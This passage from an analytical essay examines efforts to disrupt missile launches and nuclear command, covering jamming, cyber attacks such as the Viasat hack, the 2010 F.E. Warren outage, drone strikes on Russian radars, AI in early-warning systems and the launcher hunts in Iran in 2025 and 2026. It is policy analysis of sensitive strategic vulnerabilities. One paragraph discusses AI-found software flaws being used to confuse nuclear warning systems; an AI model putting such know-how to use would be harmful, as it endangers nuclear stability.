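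Ten years after the BLADE flights, the Air Force was still developing software to characterise unfamiliar signals quickly. Harper (2026), in *‘Integration is harder than invention’*, reports that William Bailey, who then ran Air Force acquisition, used a December speech to ask companies for algorithms that the service could test in realistic conditions and that commanders would trust. Testing is hard because a cognitive system changes after delivery, so a good factory test result may not apply to the software that later flies. Haigh proposes testing how the system learns as well as what it has learned.

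### Evidence from Venezuela and Iran

The most dramatic claim for electronic attack comes from the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. President Trump credited a secret weapon, "The Discombobulator", with making Venezuelan equipment fail. "They never got their rockets off," he said, in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). He also described defenders pressing the trigger and nothing happening, according to the Washington Examiner's *What is this mysterious ‘Discombobulator’ that neutralized Venezuela’s defenses?*

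The Examiner also reports a senior official's suggestion that Trump had merged several capabilities into one weapon that doesn't exist. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a more ordinary account, in which aircraft bombed the air defences, others jammed their radars, and the cyber and space commands added effects he did not specify. CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture* also cites poor maintenance and years of corruption in the Venezuelan forces. American officials quoted by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald said that Venezuela's Russian-made S-300 and Buk systems were not connected to radar.

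If the officials are right, many of those missiles would probably have stayed on their launchers even without jamming. They were also anti-aircraft missiles, which rely on radar to find a moving target, so even complete success against them would be weak evidence that jamming could stop ballistic missiles aimed at a fixed base. According to Army Technology, the defence analyst Thomas Withington warns against assuming that Russia's newer S-400 would fail in the same way.

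Iran is a more relevant case because it was firing ballistic missiles while American jamming aircraft operated against it. The old EC-130H Compass Call flew missions there for about a month before its replacement, the EA-37B, joined the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New EA-37B Electronic Attack Planes Spotted in UK, Join Iran Fight*. The Air Force says the Compass Call's task is to degrade communications, navigation and weapon systems, according to The Aviationist's *CENTCOM Confirms EA-37B Compass Call Deployed as Part of Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

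Jamming did not stop every launch. On 27 March an Iranian ballistic missile strike on a Saudi air base reportedly damaged two of the four remaining EC-130Hs, according to Scramble's *First operational deployment of USAF's EA-37B Compass Call to the Middle East*. The jamming may still have delayed some launches or protected the bombers, but no published figures separate its effect from that of the bombs.

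### What a launch crew can do without

A crew that already has its orders, targets and codes can fire without receiving another signal, for example at a set time or after a certain event. Jamming then mainly disrupts later changes of plan. The crew may not hear that its target has moved, that aircraft are approaching or where to meet the vehicle carrying its next missile. Jamming that causes these failures suppresses the crew, even if it doesn't prevent the first launch.

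Radio jamming has no effect on buried optical-fibre cables, because they carry signals as light. An attacker can cut a cable or bomb the building at its end, but must first find and reach them. Cables suit silos and garrisons best. A mobile launcher can connect only at prepared points, so its crew must go to a place the enemy may have found in peacetime to get a secure link. National leaders have more kinds of link to choose from than launch crews do.

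Inertial guidance makes the missile itself hard to jam because it needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's turns and changes of speed, and a computer uses these measurements to work out its position. The computer needs the correct starting position, which the crew can get from a surveyed firing site if satellite navigation fails. Small errors grow during the flight, so some missiles use satellites to correct them. Losing that correction could make a conventional missile miss a runway, but it would matter little for a nuclear warhead aimed at a city.

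## Early-warning and command links

Most nuclear launch crews wait for an order, and national leaders may wait to give it until sensors report an attack. An attacker could therefore try to interfere with the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, far from the launcher.

American doctrine distinguishes the authority to command nuclear forces from the equipment used to exercise it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, which covers managing and directing the forces, planning, monitoring events and making decisions. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of doing this. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate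 NC3 systems. Many ordinary military networks also feed into them, so nobody could say exactly where NC3 begins and ends.

### From detection to launch

In the 2026 essay on counterforce, Pimpale breaks launch on warning into steps that a state must complete in order within the incoming missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes between the United States and either Russia or China. The table lists the steps and the kinds of backup a state might have at each.

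| Step | What does the work | Effect of a disruption | Possible backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites, then radars | Late, partial or missing warning | The other kind of sensor; detectors of nuclear explosions |
| Assessment | Warning centres and their computers | Doubt about whether the attack is real, how large it is or who launched it | A second centre; calls to the sensor crews |
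| Decision | The leader and advisers | Less time, or no contact with the leader | Other command posts and successors |
| Authentication | Codes that prove an order genuine | Crews reject a real order | A repeated order; a second source |
| Transmission | Cables, radio and satellites | The order arrives late or never | A different kind of link; aircraft |
| Launch | Crews and launch computers | Missiles do not respond | Another launch centre; aircraft |

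Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch. A ground radar has to wait until the missile rises above the horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves by the air, a radar at distance *d* can see only objects higher than about

*h* = *d*² / 2*R*

where *R* is the earth's radius, 6,371 km. At 500 km the lowest visible height is about 20 km, and at 1,000 km it is nearly 80 km. The first American warning radars, which began work in the far north in 1961, gave only about 15 minutes' notice for this reason.

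Radars can still check the satellites' warnings, because an error that affects one kind of sensor seldom affects the other. If each independently gave a false alarm on 1 percent of days, both would give one on the same day about once in 27 years.

Delay can matter as much as destruction. Suppose a state facing missiles with a 30-minute flight time needs 18 minutes to respond: 5 to assess the warning, 6 to decide, 3 to authenticate and transmit the order, and 4 for its own missiles to launch and escape. If satellites report the attack 2 minutes after launch, the state has 10 minutes to spare. If the satellites fail and the first warning comes from radar 15 minutes before impact, the state is 3 minutes short, even though every other part of its system works. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 minutes or less, which would leave too little time even without disruption.

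Transmission has the most varied backups. Silos have buried cables, while submerged submarines can receive only very low radio frequencies. The United States has aircraft that can transmit at these frequencies in place of the large ground transmitters, with about a tenth of the power. Pimpale judges a mobile launcher's radio and satellite links easier to disrupt than a silo's cables, so mobility makes a launcher harder to command even though it protects it from bombs.

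### How the three national systems differ

Much of this is secret, and most public knowledge concerns the American system. Pimpale's account of the sensors and policies gives the following comparison.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites | An established infrared network, with its replacement under way | Six Tundra satellites of a planned ten, in disputed health | A newer group, probably for early warning |
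| Warning radars | At home and in allied territory | Voronezh radars on Russian territory | Large radars, probably based on Russian technology |
| Launch on warning | Policy permits it without promising it | A 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information of a massive attack | A military document describes it as permissible |

The United States has allies that let it put radars in Canada, Greenland and Britain, closer to the path of Russian missiles. Russia has no sites close to the American missile fields, so its radars take longer to confirm a satellite's report of a launch. If Russia lost its few early-warning satellites, it would lose more decision time than the United States would from the same loss.

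The three countries also differ in whether they intend to retaliate before an attack lands. In 1997 an official on the National Security Council said that American policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating". Soviet planners also long expected to ride out an attack, partly because they trusted their silos to survive. China appears to be moving toward launch on warning, though in *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) expected it to adopt this only temporarily in a crisis, if at all. Pimpale suspects that all three would in practice wait for at least one explosion, but an attacker who relied on that guess would be taking a large risk.

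### Blocking, blinding and false warning

"Disrupting" nuclear command can mean blocking an order to fire, blinding the warning system or creating a false warning. Writers on cyber attack often treat these as one thing, but only the first two could help someone who wants to stop missiles.

| Disruption | What the leaders know | If they plan to launch on warning | If they plan to wait for explosions |
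|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked order | An attack is coming, but missiles do not respond | They may lose the missiles that the order does not reach in time | They can try other links for hours or days |
| Blinded sensors | Little or nothing, except perhaps that the sensors have failed | They cannot carry out the plan, or they treat the failure as the first blow | They lose time to disperse forces and find shelter |
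| False warning | An attack seems to be coming | They may start a nuclear war by mistake | They wait, and no explosion comes |

Blocking a launch order is the closest of these attacks to ordinary left-of-launch operations. A short interruption could be enough to stop a force that must fire within minutes. But it only delays retaliation from surviving submarines or mobile launchers, unless the attacker can keep every link blocked or destroy the launchers in the meantime.

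Successfully blinding a state's early-warning system might prevent it from launching on warning and still convince it that a war had begun. When a solar flare knocked out America's northern early-warning radars in 1967, leaders briefly took it for Soviet jamming. They were wrong about the cause, but the inference was reasonable, since a state planning an attack would have good reason to jam the radars first.

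So far, false warnings of missile attack have come from accidents. Around 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night reporting that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A second call corrected the first about a minute before he planned to call the president. Accounts differ on whether a training tape or a faulty chip caused the error. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state would not want to cause a false warning, because a state that believed one would most likely launch its missiles. But an intrusion meant to hide real missiles might display imaginary ones by mistake, and whoever discovers the intruder's code may be unable to tell which was intended.

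### F.E. Warren: fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The squadron's five launch control centres, each usually responsible for ten missiles, took turns checking the missiles' status. One centre began transmitting out of turn, according to Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. The crews restored contact by switching all 50 missiles to a single centre. Guards checked the silos for intruders, and the Air Force found no sign of tampering.

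The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported officials as saying that the squadron's wartime capability "was never significantly affected", because backup systems could have fired the missiles. Nobody had activated these systems, since the country was not on high alert. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in a New York Times opinion article, also published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's order or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them.

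The two accounts can be reconciled. Blair described what the underground crews could do during the outage, while the officials described what the whole force could do, including an airborne launch centre. Which matters more depends on the plan. A backup that takes an hour to get ready is still useful for retaliation after an attack, but it may be worthless for launch on warning because an ICBM's flight takes less than 45 minutes.

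The fault was a common-mode failure, in which one malfunctioning part cut off 50 of the country's 450 ICBMs. The other 400 ICBMs, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected. An accident inside a closed network also does not establish that an outsider could cause one. Blair's stronger evidence comes from the search for similar weaknesses that President Obama ordered afterward. According to officials who took part, investigators found some, including one that might have let intruders disable missiles for days or weeks, though Blair does not claim that anyone had used it.

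### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack hit KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attackers disabled most of the customer modems then active in Ukraine and many elsewhere in Europe, but did not touch the satellite. The company shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection but kept turning. Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia, and Britain specifically named Russia's military intelligence service.

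The Viasat hack at first seemed to have done serious harm to Ukraine's army, which used some of the affected modems. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, spoke in March of "a really huge loss in communications". He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that he had meant the loss of a backup, and that the army relied mainly on landlines, which kept working (*Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*). Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, mostly agree with Zhora and judge the military effect limited. Ukraine restored its satellite and internet connections within two days and soon got a better service from Starlink.

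This is the best public example of common-mode failure. One operation, timed to the start of a war, disabled tens of thousands of devices in a few hours, and the attackers did not have to locate any of them. The disruption also spread to countries that were not fighting, which would be alarming if the network had carried nuclear warnings.

The Viasat hack is much weaker evidence about nuclear links. It disrupted customers of a consumer service, while government users whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite stayed online. Ukraine kept its leaders and forces in touch by an older method, as a nuclear power would try to do. The critics' point about the front line is more relevant to mobile launchers. Zetter notes reports that Russian jamming, unrelated to the modem attack, at times forced Ukrainian commanders to drive to their troops to give orders. A missile brigade with its launchers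 spread through a forest would face much the same difficulty.

### Drone strikes on Russian radars

In late May 2024, drones struck a Russian early-warning site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and days later attacked another at Orsk. RFE/RL published satellite images of the damage at Armavir, which has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 km. According to the Arms Control Association, at least one of the two was damaged. An American official told the Washington Post that the sites had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine and that the United States had complained to Kyiv (republished by Anchorage Daily News as *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*, 2024).

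One explanation for the attack is that the radar could detect the American-made ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubted that it was much use for this. In a post that appears in Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear 'Shield'*, he wrote that at the distance of Crimea, about 500 km, the radar could not detect anything below an altitude of roughly 20 km, which matches the horizon formula. He added that it might not be connected to the air defences. If he was right, Ukraine damaged part of Russia's nuclear warning system for little military gain, but if the radar did help against ATACMS, it was a legitimate conventional target as well as a nuclear warning radar.

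The strikes show that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a strategic radar with drones, which makes physical attack look easier than hacking. They did not blind Russia, which kept its satellites and other radars. Armavir covers the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, whereas American ICBMs would come over the Arctic.

### Entanglement and its critics

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, had warned about this kind of attack for years. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), he stressed that these "were no ordinary radars". His general argument is about what he calls incidental attacks, in which one side hits a sensor or link to win a conventional battle and also weakens the other's nuclear command.

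Acton gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precise conventional missiles can reach more of the network. The United States, and probably Russia and China, run more nuclear traffic over equipment that also serves conventional forces. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer spares. All three countries have war plans that include attacks on an enemy's command links.

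*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) gives the American radar at Fylingdales in England as one example. The radar warns of nuclear missiles and could also help defend Europe against conventional ones. In a European war, Russia might bomb it simply to get its conventional missiles through. Washington would then have lost part of its nuclear warning in the middle of a war with Russia, and would have to guess why. Besides the familiar pressure to fire first, Acton names two ways this guess could go wrong. Washington could mistake the conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one, which he calls "misinterpreted warning". It could also fear that its chance to destroy or intercept Russia's nuclear missiles will soon close as more sensors fail, which he calls the "damage-limitation window".

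Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject most of this. They complain that writers on entanglement speak of "spirals" and "pressures" without explaining why a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war that would probably destroy the country. They argue that a leader whose nuclear forces come under threat usually has other options besides using them or losing them. They find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which attacks or threats involving dual-use systems led to nuclear use. They conclude that the United States can keep an enemy's dual-use systems on its target lists.

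Their demand for a clear mechanism is fair, and the two mechanisms Acton names only partly meet it. The historical argument is weaker because direct attacks on a nuclear power's warning or command systems have been rare, and a short record without disaster cannot rule out a substantial risk. If there had been ten independent attacks of this kind and none had led to nuclear use, the chance of nuclear escalation per attack could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

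The Ukrainian drone attacks on Armavir and Orsk support Kroenig and Massa's argument, because Russia lost part of its warning network and did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could hardly have mistaken the drones for the start of a nuclear strike. The same damage from American missiles during a war with NATO would be a much harder test of the argument, and that has never happened.

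### Cyber weaknesses in nuclear command

In a Chatham House commentary, Lewis and Unal extend the concern from launchers to the satellite links that support them. They note that missile forces use satellites for communication, navigation, weather forecasts and images of targets, and that the ground stations serving those satellites are also open to cyber attack. They overstate this dependence when they say that command systems and the transmission of orders all rely on space technology. The claim holds better for mobile forces than for silos, where an inertially guided missile connected by buried cable needs very little from satellites.

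They also warn that cyber weapons can spread back to the state that released them. In nuclear command, such a weapon could damage the attacker's own systems, because both sides use many of the same commercial parts and programs. Blair made a related complaint that American systems use off-the-shelf hardware and software whose makers the government cannot fully supervise.

Defences have improved where people have looked for weaknesses. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a flaw that might have let outsiders control a transmitter used to send orders to submarines. Blair writes that the Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirmation from a second source. This protects well against forged orders, but an attacker who only wants to block a real order can now target either the order or its confirmation, and stopping one might be enough.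 Safeguards against unauthorised launch conflict with guarantees of authorised launch throughout nuclear command.

### AI inside the warning system

Nuclear warning has been partly automatic for decades. Horowitz and colleagues describe older systems that follow if-then rules written by specialists and work well in predictable conditions but badly in unfamiliar ones. They think more automation, properly used, could process sensor data faster, carry orders more reliably and give leaders extra minutes to think. Those minutes would matter in the 18-minute example above. Horowitz and colleagues also expect the states most afraid of losing their second-strike capability to accept the most risk in automating.

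Machine learning could help to separate a missile from a reflection, or to notice that a sensor is failing. But if one program combines the satellite and radar data, its errors affect both, which could unintentionally remove the protection that independent sensors provide. If the program is wrong on 0.1 percent of days, the double false alarm that came once in 27 years from independent sensors would come about once in two and a half years.

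Shanahan is more worried about programs outside the formal nuclear system. In September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Intelligence analysis, image recognition and conventional planning shape what leaders believe in a crisis, and leaders may not know when AI produced the information they receive. He fears that a small early error could grow as it passes through linked models.

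Suppose an image classifier gives a 70 percent chance that vehicles leaving a base are missile launchers. A second program receives only the label "launchers" and estimates a 70 percent chance that launchers moving in this way are preparing to fire. The leaders see 70 percent, but the correct figure is 49 percent if other vehicles would mean no attack. Both programs work as designed, but the first one's uncertainty is lost because only its label is passed on. Adding a third and a fourth program in the same way would make the error worse. People who trust machines too readily under stress, a habit known as automation bias, are unlikely to correct it.

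Human checking is supposed to catch this. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping a person "in the loop" has historically included verifying and analysing what the warning system reports, as well as making the launch decision. Someone who has three minutes and a single number can make the decision but can hardly verify the warning. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which would at least let leaders know which assessments to question.

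It is unclear how far the United States has gone in using AI for nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. The New Republic found job advertisements in 2026 for engineers to apply AI to the command's work, including one to make command and control less complex. These advertisements are evidence of intention, but they do not show what any finished system does or how directly it bears on a launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) would limit AI to uses such as planning and predictive maintenance, and keep human judgement in the critical decisions.

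AI mainly helps an attacker find software flaws faster, and the same limits on access and rehearsal apply as for launchers. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale judges it "unlikely" that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but thinks that flaws of the kind Claude Mythos can find might still be used to confuse the defender, cause delay or reduce confidence. This is a judgement, not a finding, but it fits the rest of the evidence. An outright hack would have to defeat several different sensors and links at once, while a defender may lose confidence just from discovering an intruder.

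Discovering an intruder in an early-warning network could greatly affect how leaders decide to respond to a warning. Suppose that, during a crisis, leaders put the chance of an attack at that moment at 1 in 1,000. Their system detects 95 percent of real attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false warning. If it reports missiles, the chance that they are real is about 90 percent. But if the leaders have just learned that someone has been inside the network, and they raise their estimate of the chance of a false warning to 1 in 100, the chance that the reported missiles are real falls to about 9 percent.

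Leaders who are 9 percent sure that a warning is real will probably wait, which is the right choice if the warning is false, but they will lose their silos if it is true. An attacker might therefore defeat launch on warning by making the defender distrust its sensors, without altering any readings. But the attacker cannot choose how the defender responds to that distrust. The defender might wait for explosions, or it might send its mobile launchers out of garrison at the first sign of trouble, which would make them much harder to find.

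## The campaigns against Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's missile launchers while Iran was using them. These campaigns are the fullest modern test of stopping missiles before launch, but their results seem contradictory. In March 2026, Iran's missile fire fell by about 90 percent within days, yet two months later American intelligence agencies judged that Iran still had 70 to 75 percent of its mobile launchers.

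### The Scud hunt of 1991

Launcher hunts are usually compared with the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft had no confirmed kills of Iraqi mobile launchers. An extract from the US Air Force's survey of the war, in Frontline's *weapons*, explains why. Iraqi crews made more than 80 percent of their launches at night, from sites that American intelligence had not identified before the war. Strike aircraft crews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack in only 8 cases. Even an F-15E circling nearby was unlikely to find the launcher before it reached a hiding place.

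The Air Force had been slow to learn from its own tests. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, describes a flight trial before the war in which crews found launchers less than half the time even with exact coordinates, and hardly ever when the missile was lying flat. After the war, analysts estimated that Iraq had roughly 36 mobile launchers, just over a third of the 100 or so that aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed.

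The coalition destroyed 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, but Iraq never tried to use them. In 1943 and 1944, the Allies similarly bombed 96 large launch sites built for Germany's V-1 flying bombs, but Germany used at most two of them. It moved to small, camouflaged sites and launched about 80 V-1s a day in the summer of 1944 despite thousands of Allied sorties.

Yet the Scud hunt had some effect. Iraq fired 49 missiles in the first ten days and 39 in the remaining thirty or so, a drop of about 73 percent in its daily rate, without one confirmed launcher kill. The Air Force survey attributes the drop to the danger to crews and to attacks on roads between storage and launch areas. But Iraq's rate recovered in the final two weeks, and on 25 February a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

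### Israel's twelve-day war in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, aiming mainly at its nuclear and missile programmes. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* reports that about 200 fighters dropped more than 330 weapons in the first attacks. Over the following days they repeatedly attacked launchers, missile stores and factories. Armed drones stayed over western and central Iran around the clock and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire. Israel also attacked missile trucks, crews loading launchers, and engineering vehicles reopening damaged launch sites.

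By 16 June Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers. Nobody has published an independent inspection, but Lair's *Shallow Ramparts* plausibly explains how the hunt could have gone so much better than in 1991. Iran keeps many of its missiles in underground bases called missile cities. The tunnels protect launchers from bombs, but a launcher has to drive out to fire, and Israel knew where many of the entrances were. Because the bases had no effective air defences, Israeli aircraft could hit launchers as they emerged and then bomb the entrances to trap the rest.

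Iran fired about 500 missiles in the war, and analysts have identified only 50 to 60 impacts in Israel. None of its salvos was as large as the one it fired in October 2024. Small, poorly coordinated salvos are easier to intercept, so the launcher hunt helped missile defence even when it didn't stop a launch. Even so, Lair estimates that the United States and Israel used interceptors worth $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion.

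Israel's success against the launchers did not last long either. Iran built new ones after the war, and The Times of Israel's *IDF* (2026) describes this as relatively simple for Iran.

### The opening of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Dan Caine said US Cyber Command and US Space Command were the "first movers", disrupting Iran's communications and sensors. More than 100 aircraft followed, along with Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The opening attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

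At first American aircraft fired long-range missiles from beyond the reach of Iran's defences. By 4 March they were moving overhead, where they could use cheaper guided bombs and strike soon after a sighting. Caine said that day that much of the surveillance force was hunting launchers and drones, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. (The Pentagon now uses the name Department of War, and Pete Hegseth heads it.)

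American forces also tried to close the routes out of suspected missile bases by laying mines, according to an investigation by the research group Bellingcat cited by Secretaryrofdefenserock. The coalition had used mines the same way in 1991. A mined road can keep a launcher in its tunnel without anyone having to find the launcher.

The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days up to the ceasefire of 7 April. Of these, 4,000 were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. Dynamic targets would include moving launchers, but also boats, other vehicles and drones, so we can't tell from this figure how many launchers American forces found.

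AI tools, including the Pentagon's Maven system, helped American staff select targets. Maven began by analyzing drone video and now puts detections and intelligence reports from many sources on one map, where staff can compare them, propose a target and match it with a weapon. Its main benefit against mobile launchers should be to shorten the time between a sighting and a strike.

Iran's missile fire fell quickly. Caine said on 4 March that its daily ballistic missile launches were down 86 percent from the first day, and about a week later he put the fall at 90 percent, according to Fox's *U.S. disrupts Iran missile, drone and naval capabilities*. Counts from the countries under attack show a similar drop. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 165 missiles in the first two days and then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days, a fall of about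 90 percent in the daily average. Iran fired about 100 missiles at Israel on the first day and about a dozen on 7 March, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The fall is well established because radars track missiles in flight and three governments reported much the same trend, but its cause is much less certain.

### The wartime count of launchers

Israel supplied most of the wartime figures on launchers, and its wording varied. Dawn's *Israel army claims dismantled around 300 Iranian missile launchers since Saturday* (2026) reports the army's claim that it "dismantled" launchers, while LBCI's *Israel army chief says over 60 percent of Iran's missile launchers destroyed* (2026) reports the military chief's claim that launchers were destroyed. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) gives the clearest account because it separates destroyed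 launchers from damaged ones.

American estimates became public through leaks, first to CNN and then to The Wall Street Journal. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues wrote the CNN report, and Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reports the Journal's findings. Ynet's *US intelligence* compares the CNN figure with an Israeli one.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
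| By 4 March | Israeli army | About 300 "dismantled" | Dawn |
| 5 March | Israel's military chief | Over 60 percent destroyed | LBCI |
| About 8 March | Israeli military | 75 percent destroyed, up from 65 percent two days earlier | The Jerusalem Post |
| 11 March | Israeli officials | A third destroyed, a third unusable, about 160 of 500 left | The Algemeiner |
| Mid-March | Israeli military | About 70 percent of 500 destroyed or disabled | The Times of Israel |
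| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israeli officials | About 25 percent operational, excluding buried ones | Ynet |
| 11 April | US and Israeli officials | More than half destroyed or blocked underground | Kyiv Post |

The Israeli figure rose to 75 percent on about 8 March and then fell to about 70 percent, although the bombing continued. Israel may have corrected its count, Iran may have repaired some launchers, or the two figures may cover different things. The American and Israeli estimates of early April are compatible, although they look far apart. If Iran had 500 launchers before the war, 250 could still have been intact, with 125 trapped underground and 125 ready to fire.

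When the ceasefire began, Hegseth described Iran's missile programme as "functionally destroyed", with launchers, factories and stockpiles "depleted and decimated". None of the estimates in the table supports so strong a claim about the launchers.

### The leaked assessments and the government's reply

On 7 May The Washington Post reported a newer American assessment in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*. An official said Iran had kept about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and about 70 percent of its missiles. It had reopened almost all its underground storage sites, repaired some damaged missiles and finished assembling others that had been nearly complete when the war began.

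Five days later, the New York Times published similar figures in an article that the Oman Observer carried as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). It reported that about 70 percent of Iran's mobile launchers and a similar share of its missiles had survived. Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, although some of these were only partly operational.

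The newspaper attributed this recovery to the limited American supply of bunker-busting bombs. Commanders wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea or China, so at many sites they sealed the entrances instead of trying to destroy the tunnels and everything inside. A blocked entrance stops launches at once, but a crew with diggers can clear it. The assessments date from less than a month after the ceasefire.

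The administration rejected the reports. President Trump said that Iran had "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles left, and later called it "virtual treason" to suggest that Iran's military was doing well. Olivia Wales, a White House spokesperson, said that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or a mouthpiece for the Revolutionary Guard. The acting Pentagon press secretary, Joel Valdez, accused The New York Times of acting as a public relations agent for Iran. A senior intelligence official was more measured, telling The Washington Post that Iran's military was "badly degraded" and that the American naval blockade was ruining its economy. Those claims may well be true, and they are consistent with the leaked figures.

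Later events make Trump's 18 or 19 percent hard to believe. The fighting resumed when the United States struck Iran on 8 July in response to attacks on ships, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). On 17 July an Iranian missile attack on a base in Jordan killed two American service members. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) also describes frequent launches from a missile base at Yazd, even though American and Israeli aircraft had struck it at least five times in the spring. On 28 July Iran fired several ballistic missiles at American forces, who intercepted them all, according to Finley's *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (2026). After a lull of about a month, Iran fired on its neighbours again in early September, according to OPB's *Iran fires on its Gulf neighbors, retaliating for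 US strikes* (2026).

In November American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. They had low confidence in this estimate because it is hard to track how many missiles Iran has in storage or ready to fire, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, says that such work can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". The article also notes that even the lower figure is more than half of the estimated pre-war stock.

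Iran was also making up to 50 missiles a month by then, about half its pre-war rate. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that it relied on parts stockpiled before the war and others it could still buy abroad. In April Hegseth had said that Iran could no longer build missiles.

These numbers allow a rough check of both percentages. The Washington Post put the pre-war stock at about 2,500 ballistic missiles, so 19 percent would have been 475. Six months of production at 50 a month would have added 300, making 775 before Iran fired any, about half of the lowest November estimate. Seventy percent would have been 1,750 missiles, or 2,050 with the same production added, which is near the middle of the range. The November estimate could be badly wrong, but even its low end would have to be about twice the true number for Trump's figure to be right.

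### Suppression and destruction

Iran could fire far fewer missiles while keeping most of its launchers because the number of launchers is only one of the things that determine the rate of fire. If *L* launchers exist, a fraction *a* of them is usable on a given day, and each usable launcher fires *s* missiles, the day's total is

*F* = *L* × *a* × *s*

Destruction lowers *L*, while suppression lowers *a* and *s*. The table uses the leaked 75 percent survival rate with invented values for the rest.

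| Stage | Launchers | Usable share | Missiles a day per usable launcher | Missiles a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of war | 500 | 80 percent | 0.5 | 200 |
| Under constant attack | 375 | 20 percent | 0.25 | 19 |
| After tunnels reopen | 375 | 80 percent | 0.5 | 150 |

In this example, the attackers destroy a quarter of the launchers and cut missile fire by 91 percent. When they stop bombing and the tunnels reopen, Iran can fire at three-quarters of its original rate without building any new launchers.

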